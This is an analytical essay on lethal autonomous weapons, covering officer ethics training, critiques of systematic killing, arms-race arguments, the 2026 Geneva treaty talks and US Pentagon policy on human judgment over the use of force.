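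The study doesn't establish that courses should build up these qualities, because a quality and ethical leadership could go together without one causing the other. Suppose 100 officers served under good commanders and 100 under bad ones. Of those with good commanders, 80 believe that the organization shares their values, and 70% lead ethically, whether or not they hold that belief. Of those with bad commanders, 20 hold the belief and 30% lead ethically, again whether or not they hold it. Among all the officers who hold the belief, 62% lead ethically, compared with 38% of the others. A survey would find that the belief predicted ethical leadership, but a course that persuaded everyone of it would change nobody's conduct, and the money would be better spent on replacing the bad commanders.

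The influence could also run the other way, if officers gain moral courage by handling moral problems well. A survey depends on what officers report, and those who think well of their moral abilities may also describe their leadership generously.

It would take an experiment to find out whether training changes how officers behave, at least in a simulator. A war college could randomly assign some classes to practice with failing AI systems and give the others the usual lectures. Six months later, all the officers could go through a simulation with unannounced false alarms, scored by people who didn't know which class each officer had taken. A simulation still differs from combat, but it is much closer to it than a questionnaire is. The Swedish researchers have more modest plans and told Svensson that they would run a smaller, revised study to gather material for an ethics textbook.

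### Character inside a system for killing

Even a successful experiment would not answer a deeper objection, which Renic and Schwarz raise in *Crimes of Dispassion*. They argue that killing with lethal autonomous weapons is always systematic, and that systematic killing wears down moral restraint in the people who carry it out. If they are right, using these weapons damages, among other things, an officer's good character.

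They object to killing in which calculation, classification and optimization become paramount, though they accept that armies have always organized violence and that the laws of war are themselves a way of standardizing it. They argue that such killing harms both the targets and the people who carry it out. The targets are treated as members of a category, so differences that might have shown one of them to be innocent are overlooked. The people doing the killing become parts of a process that authorizes each act and makes it routine. One of their historical examples is the British campaign against Boer guerrillas in South Africa, in which the army organized its sweeps like a sporting shoot and measured success by the weekly "bag" of people killed, captured and wounded.

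The roboticist Ronald Arkin defends autonomous weapons by pointing out that robots can be built without the anger and frustration that lead soldiers to commit atrocities. Renic and Schwarz accept that rage causes many atrocities, but answer that some of the worst killing in history was done dispassionately. So an ethics course about mastering anger would do little for an officer who feels nothing in particular as she approves the fortieth alarm of the day. Cappuccio and colleagues, who also support these weapons, hope they will relieve soldiers of the burden of killing and so spare them moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something they believe was wrong. But some of that burden may be worth keeping if it makes an officer hesitate.

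The philosopher Deane Baker holds that AI weapons reflect the intentions of the people who decide to use them, and can therefore stay within law and ethics. On his view, a well-educated commander would be a safeguard. Renic and Schwarz call such observations true but incomplete. Engineers train these systems as well as program them, frequent updates make them harder to verify, and war zones are too messy for them to work consistently as intended. As a result, the weapons may not do what a well-intentioned commander wants.

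Their own evidence has a weakness, though. They compare autonomous weapons with colonial war, ethnic cleansing and genocide, where the people in charge often meant to destroy or uproot a population and the systems served that purpose. A patrol boat defending a harbor has a different purpose. Because their examples come from the worst cases, the comparison can't show how much of the damage came from the method and how much from the aim.

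The best defense of ethics education starts from their concession that rules of war are systems too. If organization can weaken restraint, it can also support it, and somebody has to design the organization. Educated commanders could limit how many alarms an officer handles in a shift, require a radio call before every shot and protect people who report errors. This shifts the teaching toward senior officers and procurement staff, who Kuennen thought already had too much of it. Officers at the screen need it too, but unlike senior staff, they can do little to change the system.

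Renic and Schwarz open with the case of Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who had a relatively minor role in the bombing of Hiroshima and later suffered immense guilt and became a psychiatric patient. The case counts for both sides, because Eatherly kept his conscience despite being a small part of a vast operation, but his conscience did not stop the operation.

A navy could check how far the objection applies to its own officers by logging, over several months, how often each of them calls a flagged boat before deciding. If the calls decline as steadily among officers with the new training as among the rest, Renic and Schwarz are probably right about that system, and the navy should change the officers' work before adding another course.

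## Rival states and international rules on autonomous weapons

A navy that requires a radio call before every shot fires more slowly, and a rival may refuse to adopt the same rule. Masakowski expects adversaries to accept no ethical limits on AI, and she bases much of her case for investing in it on this expectation. She also writes that security depends on nations working together, and that they need rules for using AI in war.

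### Competition and cooperation

Masakowski argues that the country that leads in AI will control information, and with it commerce, politics and war. China has said that it aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Russia and North Korea have their own strategies. She writes that these adversaries "will not be contained or constrained" by moral boundaries. She therefore thinks the democracies have "no time to waste" in building AI for defense, and that their planners should rehearse the worst cases in war games. In their 2023 chapter, Masakowski and Sivertsen warn that opponents may adopt a technology that NATO renounces.

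The history of landmines partly supports that warning. Most European states joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but Russia did not. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave the treaty, citing the threat from Russia. Most NATO members stayed in, though, so a rival's refusal to accept a limit does not force every state to drop it.

The link between leadership in AI and dominance is weaker than Masakowski suggests. She compares AI with the tank, radar and the aircraft carrier, but rivals acquired all of these. She also expects adversaries to match Western sensor networks one day. Leading in AI may give a state only a few years of advantage, which is worth having but does not justify the risks that permanent supremacy might.

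*Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington research group CNAS, argues that the real danger is that countries that think they are in an AI race will deploy unsafe systems to win it, not that they will fall behind. Many governments had come to agree with Vladimir Putin's 2017 claim that the leading nation in AI would rule the world.

Masakowski is inconsistent about which nations should cooperate. She first says that security requires "all nations" to consider working together, then that democratic nations must do so, and then that nations must defend collectively against future adversaries. If she means an alliance of democracies that pools data and money, her claims fit together, but the cooperation is part of the race. If she means all nations, she is asking governments to share information with states that she expects to exploit every vulnerability. Under either reading, she wants nations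 to share information and investment, but she does not propose that rivals agree to limit their weapons.

Masakowski's demand for rules is easier to reconcile with competition, because a country can write such rules while it competes. She says nations must develop doctrine, rules of engagement (orders on when troops may use force) and legal and ethical practices for AI, and calls this a critical step for their own security. But she does not say which rules a country should keep if a rival gains an advantage by ignoring them.

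### Whether adversaries accept limits

Masakowski makes her remark about unconstrained adversaries in a passage on war games. She writes that the players' experience limits these games, so planners should imagine a world without moral boundaries, as adversaries will. This is sensible advice even if an adversary only might break the rules, because a navy that has rehearsed only against lawful enemies may be unprepared for one that does.

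The remark needs evidence if it is read as a prediction about what adversaries will do, and Masakowski offers mostly evidence of their ambition. She cites China's investment in facial recognition and manufacturing, and Russia's use of AI to turn information into a weapon. But a government can want to lead the world in AI and spy on its own citizens without having decided to ignore the law on whom its soldiers may attack.

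States hold the UN talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary bombs. The treaty has 128 parties, and any one of them can block a decision. In 1995 the parties agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people, and China, Russia and the United States have all accepted that ban. It was easy to accept because few armies wanted the weapon, but it is still evidence that rivals will accept some limits.

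Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, reports that the convention's group of government experts adopted guiding principles in 2019. One principle is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines." In its 2023 report, the group added that states should limit the targets, duration, area and scale of a weapon's operation. Neither the principles nor the report is binding, but Russia and China could each have blocked them and did not.

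The three powers differ on what should come next:

- **Russia** has long argued that existing humanitarian law is enough. In a 2024 statement that Deveraux quotes, it called it inappropriate to bring "meaningful human control" into the talks, on the ground that such categories have no general relation to law.
- **China**, in a position paper for the talks in 2018, described the weapons at issue as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate in their effects and able to evolve beyond human expectations. It has supported a ban on using them. The invented patrol boat would fall outside this definition whenever an officer could call it off, so the ban would cost China very little.
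- **The United States** has also resisted binding rules. It has argued that militaries can use autonomous weapons lawfully within set parameters, and in 2018 gave the example of a system confined to an enemy headquarters complex.

A state can refuse a new treaty and still follow the law of armed conflict. Existing law forbids Russia to attack civilians whatever it does in Geneva, and NATO would have the same duty even if an enemy violated it. The United States has also refused new rules, so anyone who concludes from a refusal that a state accepts no limits would have to conclude the same about the United States.

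In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian forces had committed crimes against humanity by using drones to kill civilians in Kherson, in southern Ukraine. This conduct is the stronger evidence about Russia, and it supports a pessimistic view of how the country would use autonomous weapons. But human operators flew those drones and could see their victims on video, so a rule requiring human approval would not have prevented the killings.

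### Limits that serve a state's own interest

The United States has held back an autonomous weapon without a treaty requiring it to. In the 1980s the Navy fielded an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile that flew to an estimated location, searched with its own radar and attacked the ship it found, though the Navy never fired it at an enemy. A later project, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, would have searched for targets on land. According to Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense whom Deveraux quotes, the Pentagon tested it successfully but never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially with long missions and large search areas.

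A commander has reason to limit how many autonomous weapons are used, where and for how long, even if the enemy does not, because mistaken attacks can waste weapons, kill friendly troops and turn allies away. In an invented example, a weapon mistakes one civilian truck in 1,000 for a military one and passes 20 civilian trucks an hour. It has about a 2% chance of a wrongful attack in one hour and 18% in ten. If a commander launches 100 of these weapons for an hour each, they will make two such mistakes on average.

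Another such reason is the need to control a war once it has begun. A speaker on a podcast by Luisa Rodriguez worries that combat could become too fast for humans to respond, and asks, "How do you end a war that's happening at superhuman speeds?" A government would have little to offer an enemy in a ceasefire if it could not stop its own weapons.

Democracies also answer to their citizens, so a rival's choices do not determine which uses of AI they accept. In his preface to CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Work writes that the question for democracies is how to exploit AI within boundaries that their leaders and citizens find acceptable.

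However, the benefits of a limit do not always outweigh its drawbacks. For example, two navies might face each other across a strait. If either lets its boats fire without an officer's approval, its boats can fire sooner, but accidental clashes become more likely. The table shows how many boats one navy might expect to lose in a tense year, again using invented figures.

| | Rival requires approval | Rival does not |
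|---|---|---|
| **Navy requires approval** | 2 | 10 |
| **Navy does not** | 1 | 8 |

This navy loses fewer boats by dropping the approval rule, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both drop the rule and lose eight boats each, although they would have lost only two each if both had kept it. By contrast, if a navy would lose four boats a year to malfunctions without testing, but only one to the delay that testing causes, it should require boats to pass a test before deployment whether or not its rival does.

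Masakowski could be right about both competition and cooperation in a case like the approval rule. Competition would push each navy to drop the rule, and only an agreement could get them both to keep it. But the agreement would have to include the adversary, which is impossible if, as she assumes, adversaries accept no limits. It would also be hard to verify, because satellites can't show whether the software on the boats they count waits for an officer's approval.

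BABL AI's *AI Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War* (2023), written with the Stockdale Center, warns that an AI arms race could feed a security dilemma, in which each state arms to protect itself and so frightens the others into arming too. It recommends that governments reduce this risk through confidence-building measures for AI weapons and careful language about preparing for war. Masakowski's announcement that "the arms race is on" is the sort of language that could make the dilemma worse, though she wrote it for a preface and not for a government.

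### The Geneva decision of November 2026

Four main options for international policy are on the table:

- A ban would forbid lethal autonomous weapons altogether.
- A treaty with prohibitions and regulations would forbid some of them, such as those whose effects a user cannot predict, and restrict where, when and against what armies may use the rest.
- A non-binding declaration would set out good practice without creating legal duties.
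- National policy alone would leave each state to write its own rules under existing law.

In her preface and the opening pages of her chapter, Masakowski does not say whether she supports a ban or a treaty. National policy alone could meet her call for doctrine and legal practices, but a state would also need doctrine to carry out a treaty. Her position cannot be inferred from her warning about adversaries, which might lead one reader to reject a treaty as naive and another to want one with strict inspections.

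Before the November conference of the convention's parties, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules that could prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing the Guardian's reporting, says these seven states wanted a binding treaty within a year and that more than 100 states had been pushing for new law.

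Stanciuc (2026) reports in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* that Russia blocked formal negotiations. On November 21, after an all-night session, the parties settled for a weaker mandate to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, and left open whether it would be legally binding. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) describes the United States as reluctant too, and ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists accused both countries of blocking stronger language.

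The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement," while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate," according to ABC News. The campaigners have the better case. Drafting a text is more than the talks had managed in 13 years, but the states most likely to build these weapons can still block it in 2028 or agree only to terms that would not restrict them. The states that want binding rules could negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of the landmine ban did in the 1990s. They would probably get a stronger treaty, but without Russia or the United States.

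In February 2023 the United States launched the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it say they will use military AI in line with international law, have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses, test it properly and keep the ability to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The declaration could encourage good practice among allies, which is close to the narrower version of Masakowski's call for cooperation, but it does not restrain the adversaries she worries about.

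### US policy on autonomous weapons

The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012, and the January 2023 version was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive does not ban lethal autonomous weapons, but it requires senior officials to approve their development and engineers to test them against realistic countermeasures. Their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." A weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or seek further instructions.

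The 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons added ethical principles, a flowchart for approvals and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits on development, Breaking Defense reported. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) described the update as still pending, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has since issued it.

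A U.S. Senate bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, would make it Pentagon policy to use autonomy and AI as much as practicable, subject to oversight. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate panel has also approved a definition of "appropriate" judgment that would require weapons to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or stop them, and keep records of how they selected targets.

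The Pentagon is also reorganizing for autonomous war. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports on guidance for a new command that should begin operating by October 2027. If that timetable holds, the command will be operating before the experts in Geneva are due to finish their draft.

### Deveraux's proposed limits on use

Deveraux argues that the directive explains how to develop an autonomous weapon but gives commanders little help in deciding when to use one. The word "appropriate" appears in it nearly two dozen times, and he thinks its main instruction on use, to take appropriate care and obey the law, could apply to any weapon. He proposes guidance under four headings, which cover much of what Masakowski says nations need:

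- **Certification.** One organization would own the training and doctrine for these weapons. Operators would earn a formal qualification through study and simulated missions. On the patrol boat, this is where an officer should learn that five alarms in six are false.
- **Authority.** The rank needed to release a weapon would depend on the weapon and the region. A division or joint task force might control those that hunt deep in enemy territory, and a brigade or battalion the less controversial ones.
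- **Restrictions.** The Pentagon could forbid certain uses, such as attacks on people or on trucks that resemble civilian ones. Commanders would add limits for each mission from a checklist that covers the area, the type of target and how long the weapon may run without human contact.
- **Accountability.** Units would report and investigate unintended attacks, and a shared database could record them, as the armed forces already do for aviation accidents. It should also include false alarms on which an officer held fire, because they can expose a fault before anyone dies.

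The restrictions are the most valuable part because they turn a vague duty of care into instructions that an officer can follow and an investigator can check. A state can also adopt them without its rivals' consent. Deveraux warns against making them too broad and would leave most of them to the commander. That is reasonable on a changing battlefield, but it makes the result depend heavily on the commander's judgment.

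His treatment of human control is less convincing. He says that a human is always in the loop, because people design each weapon, give it a mission and decide when to launch it. By that standard, a human is in the loop when a farmer steps on a mine laid 30 years ago. He also proposes that when a trained staff completes the normal planning process, this should count as the appropriate human judgment, but a staff can complete every step and still approve a bad plan.

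In one of Deveraux's scenarios, weapons search enemy territory for command posts by looking for tents with heavy electronic emissions. A field hospital with radios and generators might fit that description. A commander could exclude the areas around known hospitals, but hospitals move during a war, and Deveraux wants to use these weapons partly where communications are poor. Under the Senate panel's rules, someone would have to be able to supervise such a weapon and stop it. If Congress means that this must be possible during the mission and not just on the test range, the rules would prohibit some of the uses he considers most valuable.
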